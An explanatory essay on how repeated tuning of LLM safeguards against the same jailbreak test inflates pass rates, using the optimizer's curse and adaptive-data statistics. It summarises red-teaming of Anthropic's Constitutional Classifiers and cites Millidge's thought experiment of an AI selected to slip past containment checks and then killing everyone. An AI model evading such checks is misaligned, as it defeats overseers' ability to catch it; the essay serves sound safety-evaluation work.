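# How far a pass rate overstates robustness when safeguards are tuned to pass tests

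## What a pass rate measures and how safeguards are tuned to it

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests that could help people do harm, and add filters to catch what the training misses. To test these safeguards, they send the system a set of harmful or manipulative prompts. The pass rate is the share of prompts it handles safely. If the rate is too low, the developer changes the system and runs the same test again, sometimes many times, until a version scores well enough to release.

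The final pass rate depends partly on the quality of the safeguard and partly on how the developer searched for it. The developer stopped at a version that scored well, and a version can score well by luck or because the changes happened to suit those particular prompts. So the pass rate tends to overstate how well the safeguard works. Two branches of statistics help to estimate by how much. One studies the optimizer's curse, the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimate to turn out worse than that estimate. The other, adaptive data analysis, studies what happens when the same data is used to answer a long series of questions, each suggested by earlier answers.

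### Safeguards, configurations and the loop

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines safeguards as technical measures that developers use to keep users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. The statistics also apply to anything else a developer adds to an AI system to stop harmful behaviour, even when no user is trying to cause it. One safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines harmful requests, such as those for nerve-agent recipes. Another is a classifier, a second model that reads the user's prompt or the main model's reply and blocks it when a harm score crosses a threshold. The cheapest is probably a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message.

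A configuration is a specific version of a safeguard, with its training run, thresholds, prompts and settings. Moving a classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 makes a new configuration, and so does adding a sentence to the system prompt. Developers can therefore produce new configurations with very little effort.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of the loop at the AI company Anthropic. The team built two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, and trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content. Before that, outside red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) tried to break simpler classifiers that ran on instructions alone. The team then trained a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a universal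 jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

So the team built another version, this one aimed at chemical weapons. It lengthened the list of harmless content, varied the training data more, switched to a smaller classifier model and reset the thresholds. To choose the thresholds, it tested configurations with different combinations of input and output thresholds on the same dataset of jailbreak attempts. It kept the one that blocked the most attempts while staying under fixed limits on wrongful refusals. Some of the attacks in the dataset had come from internal red teaming of earlier prototypes. The new version blocked 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and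 raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

"Held-out" there means that the 5,681 attempts used techniques absent from the variations in the training data. They were still a subset of the jailbreak dataset on which the team tuned the thresholds. With two thresholds and thousands of attempts, that tuning can't have moved the 95% result much. A developer who rewrites the training data twenty times after reading the failures could inflate the result much more.

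Repeatedly testing and improving safeguards is reasonable. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly and improve them, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. But once safeguards have been tuned to pass a test, their final pass rate on it can overstate their robustness.

### Where the worry comes from

Tuning a safeguard to its test breaks the basic machine learning rule against training on test data. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) applies this rule to safety with an imaginary contest for AI cooking assistants. The organiser hands out sample safety questions, such as whether to take chips out of boiling oil with your fingers, and the contestants tune their systems to answer them safely. If the organiser then scores the systems on the same questions, they all show zero risk, even though they would still fail on new ones. Gal adds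 that keeping the questions secret is only a partial cure, because contestants can still overfit to the quirks of the test if they learn only whether each version did better than the last.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) made a similar point about data held back for checking in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. An analyst who uses that data repeatedly, and lets each result guide the next step, can easily overfit to it.

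The most concrete version of the rule for AI testing is in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It recommends that evaluators experiment freely on a tuning set of 70–80% of the test items, and keep the other 20–30% as an evaluation set that they don't look at until tuning is over. NAAIMES ranks failing to separate the two sets among the most common and consequential mistakes, and asks evaluators to record every change they tried. The guide covers tests of what a model can do, not tests of safeguards, but the logic of the split applies to both. The US standards agency NIST has also launched a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

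The AI researcher Beren Millidge applied the rule to AI containment in a blog post of August 2022. Much of the post is fairly hopeful. If a dangerous AI has to get past several defences at once, such as isolation from the internet and monitoring of its internal reasoning, the chances of getting past each one multiply, and the product can be small even when every defence is weak. Millidge conceded that this calculation is too optimistic, because a capable adversary makes the defences fail together. He then named multiple selection and overfitting as the more likely danger. In his thought experiment, a safety team repeatedly tests an AI in the same environment, adjusting it after each failure, until it passes every check. The team has unintentionally selected for an AI that gets through those checks, and when they deploy it, it kills everyone. Millidge did not estimate how quickly this effect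 builds up, or whether it would be large for the more ordinary safeguards that companies use now.

### Measured and true failure rates

Failure rates are easier to work with than pass rates when failures are rare. A safeguard with a 98% pass rate fails twice as often as one with a 99% pass rate, though the two pass rates look similar. The measured failure rate is the share of test prompts on which the safeguard fails. The true failure rate is the rate over some stated population of attempts, of which the test prompts are a sample.

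That population is partly hypothetical, but it is useful. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks readers to suppose that a test's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen pool of similar questions, so that the test score estimates the score on the whole pool. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. For a safeguard, the second kind of accuracy matters more, because attackers don't have to pick from the developer's list.

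The usual measure of how far the estimate strays from the truth is the standard error. For a true failure rate p and n independent prompts it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p at 2% and n at 500, the standard error is about 0.63 percentage points. On most tests of that size, a safeguard with a true failure rate of 2% will show a failure rate between 0.8% and 3.2%, which is two standard errors either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

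According to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, the common jailbreak datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some published evaluations use as few as 40 of them. With 100 prompts, a 2% failure rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is 70% of the rate itself.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but related prompts provide less information than their number suggests. In Miller's example, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. Something similar must apply to the 5,681 attempts that Sharma and colleagues used, because they all target the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The simple formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for their 95% figure, but the real uncertainty is larger, perhaps much larger.

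When a test finds no failures, the formula breaks down, because setting p to zero gives an error of zero. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n when n is more than about 30. Zero failures in 500 prompts therefore puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on the true failure rate. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial showed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for people who summarise such trials, pairs it with the questions of how thorough the search for side effects was and how many patients took part. Both questions also apply to safeguard tests, where an automated grader, rather than a doctor, usually looks for failures.

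The 0.6% bound is valid only if the developer chose the configuration before running the test. If the developer tried several configurations until one scored zero, the calculation's assumption no longer holds.

Keeping clean data for the final check limits how low a failure rate a developer can claim. A developer with 500 prompts who follows the NAAIMES proportions has 100 to 150 left for the evaluation set. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on those supports only an upper bound of 2% to 3% on the failure rate. Claiming a rate below 1% takes 300 untouched prompts without a single failure, which means collecting 1,000 to 1,500 prompts at those proportions. NAAIMES does say that the proportions are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set is what matters. I suspect a lot of test reuse happens because prompts are scarce and the clean number is less impressive.

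### Two gaps between the test and real use

A developer wants to know how the safeguard will do against real users, and the measured rate can miss that in two places. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, needed to separate them when they rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks and found that models scored worse on the new images. They split the drop into an adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning models to the old test, a distribution gap, which comes from differences between the old kind of image and the new, and ordinary sampling error. The same split works for safeguards. Write m for the failure rate on the reused test, f for the average failure rate on fresh tests (new prompts of the same kind, which played no part in the tuning) and r for the failure rate in real use. Then

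r − m = (f − m) + (r − f)

The left side is the overstatement in real use. The first bracket is the part due to reuse. The second is mismatch error, which would remain even if the developer had unlimited prompts of the tested kind. The pass rate on any single fresh test will vary around f by its standard error, but it is as likely to fall below f as above it.

Tuning a safeguard against the test tends to widen the first gap because the developer keeps whatever lowers m. Some of those changes also lower f, but others only help on the 500 test prompts. Suppose a safeguard fails on ten prompts, and the developer adds training examples modelled closely on six of them. On the next run it may fail on only four, a rate of 0.8%, while its failure rate on fresh prompts stays close to 2%. Chance also contributes, because a rerun of an equally good configuration will sometimes give a lower m, and the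 developer keeps that result.

The second gap can widen even when every improvement is real. Beyer and colleagues point out that widely used safety datasets consist mostly of short, single-turn English prompts with a repetitive structure. Suppose such prompts make up 80% of harmful attempts in real use, and the safeguard fails on 2% of them. It fails on 6% of the remaining attempts, which come in other languages or over long conversations. The overall failure rate is 2.8%, so the mismatch error is 0.8 points. The developer then works against the test until the failure rate on the tested kind of prompt is 0.5%. The overall failure rate falls to 1.6%, but the mismatch error grows to 1.1 points because the safeguard improved only on the tested kind. Attackers widen the gap further when they change their methods in response to the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this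 problem. Their improved classifiers did better than the prototype on a sample of the red teamers' prompts, but the red teamers had written those prompts against the prototype.

How much either gap grows in practice is an empirical question. A change to the safeguard that generalizes beyond the test lowers m, f and r together, so reusing the test does little harm in that case.

### A running example

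The first gap is easy to calculate in a simplified case. A developer tests safeguards on 500 prompts and passes any configuration with at most 5 failures, a measured failure rate of at most 1%. The developer has a set of candidate configurations, each with a true failure rate of 2% on prompts of this kind. The case covers only prompts of the tested kind, so the mismatch error is zero.

The assumption that all the candidates are equally bad is deliberately harsh, since real tinkering usually improves something, and it means that a pass can only be luck. The average candidate will show 10 failures, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so the pass mark is 1.6 standard deviations below the average. Any configuration that passes will have a measured failure rate of 1% or less but a true rate of 2%. Its pass rate will therefore be overstated by at least one percentage point, and it will let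 through at least twice as many harmful attempts as its measured failure rate implies.

Error bars would give some warning. By the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method that Beyer and colleagues use, five failures in 500 prompts give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%, which includes the true rate. But the pass mark applies only to the measured rate, and each candidate has about a 6.5% chance of meeting it. A developer with a few dozen candidates to try will probably find one that passes.

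## The optimizer's curse: why the best-scoring safeguard looks better than it is

Each configuration in the running example has a 6.5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of k configurations passes is

1 − (1 − 0.065)ᵏ

If a developer tries different configurations of a safeguard without improving it, the chance that at least one passes is 49% with ten configurations, 87% with thirty and 99.9% with a hundred.

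Each test in that series gives a fair estimate of its configuration's pass rate, as precise as 500 prompts allow. The overestimate arises only when the developer picks the best result and treats its score as the true pass rate.

### Why the best estimate is usually too good

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They imagine a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many repeated analyses. But the highest estimate probably belongs to an option whose error happened to be favourable, so on average the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler call the average shortfall the expected disappointment. For safeguards, the best score is the lowest failure rate, so the chosen safeguard's measured failure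 rate is too low on average, and the expected disappointment is the average amount by which the test overstates its robustness.

Their simplest case has three options, all worth exactly zero. The decision maker estimates each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate has a one-in-two chance of falling below zero, so all three do only one time in eight. The other seven times, the highest estimate is above zero and the decision maker expects a gain that isn't there. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 85% of the standard error of a single estimate.

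The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the bell curve or on the options being equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof, which runs as follows for safeguards. Call the configuration with the lowest measured failure rate c, and the one that is really the best b. As before, m is the measured rate and f the true one. Since the developer picked the lowest measured rate, m(c) can't be higher than m(b). Since b is really the best, f(c) can't be lower than f(b). Therefore

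f(c) − m(c) ≥ f(b) − m(b)

The right side is the error in b's score. Which configuration is really the best doesn't depend on the test results, so that error averages zero. The left side is the overstatement for the chosen configuration, which must therefore average at least zero. The proof doesn't require the scores to be independent.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages. The result applies to any setting that someone tunes by minimizing an average over data, and the paper connects it to overfitting in machine learning. A classifier threshold is one such setting, because a developer who slides it along a scale still picks the value that did best on a particular sample, even without listing a set of options.

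### How the luck grows with the number of options

The proof gives only the direction, and the size depends on how many options there are. Write m(k) for the average of the highest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. By symmetry, it is also how far below the average the lowest draw falls. Smith and Winkler tabulated it up to ten options, where it is 1.54. It reaches 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000. Chen and Tyler (1999) found a good approximation that a spreadsheet can handle:

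m(k) ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/k))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. For 1,000 options, the formula gives 3.22, which is within 1% of the exact value.

So m(k) grows slowly, and most of the overstatement comes from the early attempts. Three attempts already give 0.85. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about one standard error, which is less than going from one to 10 adds, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds even less.

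For the running example, the exact binomial distribution (the distribution of a count of failures) gives these figures:

| Configurations tried | m(k) | Chance that at least one passes | Failures in 500 shown by the best one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.5% | 10 (2.0%) |
| 10 | 1.54 | 49% | 5.5 (1.1%) |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99.9% | 3.2 (0.6%) |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | nearly 100% | 1.7 (0.3%) |

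All of these configurations have a true failure rate of 2%, so the best-scoring one of a hundred appears to fail less than a third as often as it really does.

Multiplying m(k) by the standard error gives a quick estimate of the same thing, but it runs a little high when failures are rare. The failure count has a standard deviation of 3.1, so for a hundred configurations the shortcut puts the best one at 10 − 2.51 × 3.1, or about 2 failures, where the exact answer is 3. For a thousand, it gives slightly less than zero. The error arises because the count can't go below zero, so low counts bunch together while high counts spread out.

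Ordinary error bars don't solve this problem. The 95% interval for five failures in 500 included the true rate of 2%, but the interval for three failures, about 0.1% to 1.7%, excludes it. Like the bound from the rule of three, the interval is valid only for a configuration the developer fixed in advance.

Many developers would stop at the first configuration that passes instead of testing all hundred and taking the best. In this example, that configuration shows 4.4 failures on average, or 0.9%, which is still more than a percentage point below its true failure rate.

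The same arithmetic applies wherever someone can submit many entries and publish the best, including on chatbot leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares raw winning scores on these leaderboards with adjusted ones.

### When configurations really differ

Smith and Winkler describe equally good options as, in a sense, the worst possible case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Real configurations, such as system prompts, differ in quality, so a developer who measures them all will tend to find the better ones. The question is how much of a good score comes from quality and how much from luck.

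Suppose the true failure rates of the candidates are spread around an average a with a standard deviation s, and that each test adds an independent error with standard deviation e. Suppose both follow the bell curve. Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The lowest of k measured rates will on average be

a − m(k) × √(s² + e²)

Only part of that distance below the average is real. With bell curves, the real part of any configuration's distance from the average is, on average, the fraction s²/(s² + e²), which is the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences. The rest is luck, and it is the overstatement:

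expected overstatement = m(k) × e² / √(s² + e²)

If s is zero, every candidate is equally good and the overstatement is m(k) × e, as in the three-option case. If s is much larger than e, it almost disappears.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same fraction to AI systems that generate candidate changes to themselves, test them and adopt the winner. It predicts the winner's true advantage over the average candidate by multiplying the measured advantage by s²/(s² + e²). To estimate s, it subtracts the part of the spread in measured scores that sampling error would produce, and treats a negative result as zero. A safeguard developer can do the same, but needs the scores of the rejected configurations as well as the winner's.

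If the true failure rates of a set of candidates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each candidate is tested on 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/500), or 1.34 points. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of 2.41 points, and true differences account for 69% of their variance. With a hundred candidates, the lowest measured rate is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, at 10 − 2.51 × 2.41, or about 4.0%. That candidate's expected true rate is 10 − 0.69 × 6.05, or about 5.8%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates and includes the true rate of the candidate that a perfect test would have picked.

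| Candidates | Measured rate of the chosen one | True rate of the chosen one | True rate of the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 3.5% |

The developer who tried a hundred configurations got one that fails on 5.8% of prompts, compared with 10% for a configuration picked at random. The developer who tried a thousand did better still. In this model, more searching never makes the chosen safeguard worse on average. But 31% of the apparent gain is luck, however long the search. The score therefore improves faster than the safeguard does, and becomes less accurate as the safeguard gets better.

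The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, placing the fault in a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions are worth, not in the decisions themselves. Smith and Winkler keep the search and correct the estimate with Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls each score towards a prior expectation.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the gap between the winner's score and its own true value, the gap between that score and the true value of the truly best option, and the regret, which is the value lost by not picking that option. In the hundred-candidate example, these are about 1.9 points, 1.0 point and a little under 1 point. For a claim about a safeguard that a company is about to release, the relevant figure is the 1.9-point gap, because users and attackers will encounter the chosen configuration, not the truly best one.

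These figures are rough. The calculation uses the same standard error for every configuration, but a configuration that fails on 5% of prompts has a smaller standard error than one that fails on 10%. It also ignores the skew in failure counts seen in the running example. Accounting for both reduces the overstatement in the hundred-candidate case to perhaps 1.5 points. The formula is more useful for seeing which factors matter than for precisely correcting a published number.

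A larger test greatly reduces the overstatement. The error e is squared in the numerator of the formula, so quadrupling the prompts to 2,000 cuts the overstatement in the hundred-candidate case from 1.9 points to 0.5. If the candidates were equally good, the same increase would only halve the overstatement, in line with the standard error. The larger test also helps the search find a better configuration, with a true failure rate of 5.2%.

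Early on, a developer compares very different safeguards, so s is large and most of the difference in scores is real. Later, the candidates are small variations on each other and failures are rare. Suppose the average failure rate is now 2%, the true spread is half a point and the test still has 500 prompts. The standard error is 0.63 points, which is larger than the true spread. The best-scoring of only ten candidates will have a measured failure rate of about 0.8% and a true failure rate of about 1.5%. So the score can easily be least reliable in the final round of tuning, when a safeguard gets over the pass mark.

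### How quickly the curse fades as options separate

The optimizer's curse still matters when one option is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and measured the expected disappointment as the gap Δ grew. Their original figures were too low, and they published a correction in 2007 after a reader pointed out an error in the simulation. With a gap of one standard error between neighbouring options, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. With a gap of two standard errors, the decision maker picks the best one 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.21 standard errors, compared with 0.05 in the original.

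Picking the right configuration nearly every time doesn't make its score accurate, because the best option is more likely to win when its own error is favourable. The corrected figures deserve more attention, since the wrong column is still in circulation, for example in Ben-Haim's lecture notes.

### An example from AI agents

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) measures the effect directly. The researchers revised a harness, the software and instructions that let a language model work as an agent, in rounds with two candidates each. In three rounds, the candidates they accepted had scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but the same harnesses scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. The average drop was 0.03, about a tenth of the original score.

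That is more than the formula predicts for a choice between two candidates. For two options, m(k) is 0.56, and the paper puts the standard deviation of a single run at about 0.023, so the better of two equally good candidates should look at most about 0.013 too good. The difference may be due to chance, since three rounds are very few and the paper presents them as an illustration of the pitfall. But an accepted candidate has also beaten the existing harness, which is a further selection beyond the choice between the two.

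A lucky score can also distort later decisions. In one series of rounds, such a score became the reference that later candidates had to beat, and the researchers rejected eight in a row for falling short of it by no more than noise. A safeguard team that requires candidates to beat its best score so far could reject real improvements in the same way. To fix this, the researchers measured each accepted harness again before judging the next candidate.

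### Noisier tests win more often

The configurations in a search don't always get the same number of test prompts. A developer may run all 500 on a fast classifier but only 100 on a slow one, or on attacks that need a human red teamer. Picking the highest score then favours the configurations with the noisiest measurements.

Suppose the developer applies the 1% pass mark to both tests. A configuration with a true failure rate of 2% passes the 100-prompt test if it fails at most once, which happens 40% of the time. It passes the long test only 6.5% of the time. Even a configuration with a true failure rate of 3% passes the short test 19% of the time, about three times as often as the 2% configuration passes the long one. If some configurations take the short test and others the long one, the winner will therefore often be one that the developer has tested on only 100 prompts.

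When some tests are noisier than others, the curse can spoil the choice of configuration as well as its score. If all the tests are equally noisy and the developer has no other reason to prefer one configuration, the best-scoring one is still the best bet. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) illustrates the problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and one of them says 60. Someone who picks the highest label takes that box and gets five fewer coins than the correctly labeled box holds.

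### Similar configurations count as fewer

The formula so far assumes that the random errors in the configurations' scores are independent. They are far from independent when a developer reuses one set of 500 prompts and changes one sentence of a system prompt at a time, because most of the configurations will fail on the same few prompts. If the set happens to contain fewer hard prompts than usual, all the scores will be too high.

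Smith and Winkler illustrate the optimizer's curse with two options of equal value, each with an even chance of a high or a low estimate. If the estimates are independent, at least one is high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks it, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the estimates always move together, both are high half the time and both are low half the time, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average. If they are negatively correlated, the overestimate should be larger than if they are independent.

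For many configurations of equal quality, the effect is easy to work out. If every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part that all the configurations share and a part of its own. The developer can only select on the part of its own, which has a standard deviation of e√(1 − ρ). The expected overstatement shrinks to

m(k) × e × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75 between configurations, the overstatement is half as large as it would be if they were independent. Picking the best of a hundred such configurations produces a bias of 1.25 standard errors, about the same as picking the best of six independent ones. For safeguards with a 2% failure rate, a correlation of 0.75 means that when one configuration fails on a prompt, any other also fails on it roughly three times out of four. That seems plausible for configurations that differ by small edits to one system prompt.

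The number of attempts alone is therefore a poor guide to how much selection inflates the best score. A hundred thresholds on the same classifier may count as only a handful of independent attempts, while a hundred separate training runs on different data could count as most of a hundred. The error that all the configurations share doesn't bias the result in the developer's favour, but it can still make every score too high or too low, and comparing the configurations with each other won't reveal it.

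### Many small choices

Luck can also inflate a safeguard's score a lot even when the developer doesn't appear to have tried many configurations. Gelman studied this version of the problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in a 2007 paper, independently of Smith and Winkler. They looked at decision trees, in which someone picks the better of two options separately in each of many situations and then averages the estimated payoffs. Each choice adds a small upward bias, and averaging doesn't remove it because the biases all go in the same direction.

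Safeguards are easy to tune this way. Suppose the 500 prompts cover ten categories of harm, with 50 prompts in each, and the developer tests two settings of the classifier for each category. Every setting has a true failure rate of 2%, so it fails on average once in 50 prompts. The better of two independent results averages 0.48 failures. If the developer picks the better setting in every category, the combined safeguard averages 4.8 failures in 500 prompts, a measured failure rate just under 1%, although its true rate is still 2%.

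The developer ran only two full tests. If it had chosen between two whole configurations, the better one would have shown about 8 failures. Choosing by category instead means picking from 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, which halves the measured failure rate without any real improvement.

### Auctions and regression to the mean

Several of these papers call the effect the winner's curse, a name from the study of auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote about bidding for drilling rights in 1971. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every company, but each company's experts make their own estimate. The engineers said that a bidder who wins a tract against 50 others should feel ill, because companies with high estimates bid more, and so the winner tends to be the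 company whose experts were most over-optimistic.

In Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. Selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' strong tendency to guess low. Similarly, if a grader counts some safe answers as failures, a safeguard's test scores would be too low on average, but the best score in a long series could still be too high.

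An auction of this kind resembles the running example, because all the estimates are of the same thing and differ only through error. But the right bid is hard to work out. Having more rivals is a reason to bid higher in order to win, but also a reason to bid lower, because winning against more rivals is stronger evidence of having overestimated the value. Thaler notes that the curse can't occur if all the bidders are rational. A developer choosing between safeguards has no rivals, has all the estimates, and knows, or could know, how many there were.

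Regression to the mean is more closely related to the optimizer's curse. When people measure something noisy and get an extreme result, a repeat measurement tends to be nearer the average. This happens at both extremes, whether or not anyone chooses between the results. In the hundred-candidate example, the worst configuration shows a failure rate of about 16% but has a true rate of about 14%. No one is misled into releasing it, so the difference causes no disappointment. The optimizer's curse is the disappointment that regression to the mean causes when someone picks the best-scoring candidate and takes its score at face value. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, is broader than either, since it can apply to a test with no noise.

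People often misread a drop in performance on a retest. SciTechDaily, in an article on research into the winner's curse in policy trials, describes a US job programme in San Jose whose workers earned about $6,500 a year more than their peers outside it. The Department of Labor then set up the programme in another 12 cities, and the gains didn't repeat. Perhaps the San Jose figure was too high to begin with, and nothing went wrong in the other cities. Similarly, a safeguard team may retest its chosen configuration on fresh prompts and find a failure rate of 5.8%, where the original test showed 4.0%. This doesn't have to mean that the new prompts are harder or that the safeguard has got worse, because the original rate may have been too low.

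## Adaptive testing: when each attempt depends on earlier results

When tuning a safeguard, a developer usually tests one configuration, looks at the result and writes the next in response. Adaptive attempts like these can inflate a score far more than picking the best of a fixed list can. The developer in the running example could have written such a list, with all hundred configurations, before testing the first. A short calculation would then give the inflation from extra attempts, which is small.

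### What a hundred attempts cost when the list is fixed

The rule of three comes from (1 − f)ⁿ, the chance that a configuration with true failure rate f passes all n prompts. That chance is never more than e^(−fn), so for any risk of error δ that the developer will accept, a clean result on one configuration supports the bound

f ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) proves this as a special case of a more general bound. With δ at 5% and 500 prompts, the special case gives 0.6%.

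Now suppose the developer has a list of k configurations and will release one that shows no failures. The danger is that some configuration on the list has a true failure rate above a level c and still passes every prompt. For any single configuration with such a rate, the chance of passing is at most e^(−cn). The union bound is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of the k misleads the developer is at most k × e^(−cn). Setting this equal to δ gives

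c = ln(k/δ) / n

With 95% confidence, every configuration on the list that shows no failures has a true failure rate of at most c, including whichever one the developer releases. For 100 configurations and 500 prompts, c is ln(2,000)/500, or about 1.5%.

| Configurations on the list | Upper bound after no failures in 500 prompts | Prompts needed to keep the bound at 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 500 |
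| 10 | 1.1% | 880 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 1,270 |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 1,650 |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 2,040 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds less than half a percentage point. A developer with a list of ten thousand configurations needs only about four times as many prompts as a developer with a single configuration.

The same method works when the chosen configuration fails a few times. The developer divides the 5% by the number of attempts and computes the exact binomial bound at that stricter level. In the running example, five failures in 500 give an upper bound of about 2.1% after one attempt and about 3.4% after a hundred. The best of a hundred equally bad configurations had three failures, so its corrected bound is about 2.8%, which is above the true rate of 2%.

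The union bound holds whether or not the scores are independent. If the hundred configurations are near copies of each other, their scores are correlated and the true risk is smaller, but the bound still corrects for all hundred. The 5% doesn't have to be split evenly. A developer who expects to release one particular configuration can reserve half of the 5% for it and split the rest among the other 99. For a configuration with no failures in testing, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.74% if it is the one the developer expects to release and 1.66% if it is one of the others. The developer has to choose the split before seeing any results.

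That condition applies to the whole method. Langford describes a test as a game between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner must commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples. A list of a hundred configurations meets this requirement if the developer finishes it before learning anything about the test examples.

### What changes when results feed back

The formula (1 − f)ⁿ treats each test prompt as a random draw with a chance f of defeating the configuration. This is reasonable only if the configuration was not shaped by those prompts. If a developer writes instructions to cover the prompts that the last configuration failed, the next one may be nearly certain to pass all 500, whatever its true failure rate.

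Keeping the prompts secret only partly solves the problem, as Gal noted. In *The reusable holdout*, a post on Google's research blog, Hardt (2015) writes that the problem begins when a team in a machine learning competition changes its model in response to a score, which makes the model depend on the test data.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the dependence as a formula. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the successive configurations and R₁, R₂ and so on are their scores, then

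f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

Here A stands for the developer's whole way of responding to results. The scores depend on which prompts happened to be in the test, so each new configuration chosen in response to those scores also depends on those prompts.

The union bound still holds if we count every configuration that the developer might have reached, but it becomes much looser. A score on 500 prompts has 501 possible values, from no failures to 500. If the developer responds to each score in a fixed way, there is one possible first configuration, up to 501 possible second ones, up to 501² third ones, and so on. All of these are determined before anyone draws the test prompts, so the union bound covers them. After a test with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.8% on the second attempt, 3.1% on the third and 11.8% on the tenth. Each further attempt adds 1.2 percentage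 points, and by the 81st the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

When each attempt depends on earlier results, the amount an attempt adds to the bound does not shrink as attempts accumulate, as it does on a fixed list, where the hundredth attempt adds about 0.002 points. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same kind of counting for AI agents that modify themselves, but counts histories of accept-or-reject decisions, which are far fewer than histories of scores.

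### A hundred random rules

A very simple sequence of attempts can do nearly as much damage as the tree count allows. Blum and Hardt present a standard demonstration of this as an attack on competition leaderboards. In the version here, the rules being tested try to classify 500 prompts as harmful or harmless, and each prompt is equally likely to be either.

1. The developer writes 100 rules. Each one labels every possible prompt "harmful" or "harmless" by the toss of a coin, so its true accuracy is exactly 50%.
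2. The developer scores each rule on the 500 prompts. The standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 percentage points, so most scores fall between 45.5% and 54.5%.
3. The developer reverses every rule that scored below half. A rule that scored 48% now scores 52%.
4. The developer combines the hundred rules by majority vote and scores the combination on the same 500 prompts.

The combination scores about 64% on the test, compared with about 56% for the best single rule after the reversals. The combination's true accuracy is still 50%, because on a new prompt all hundred rules are guessing at random.

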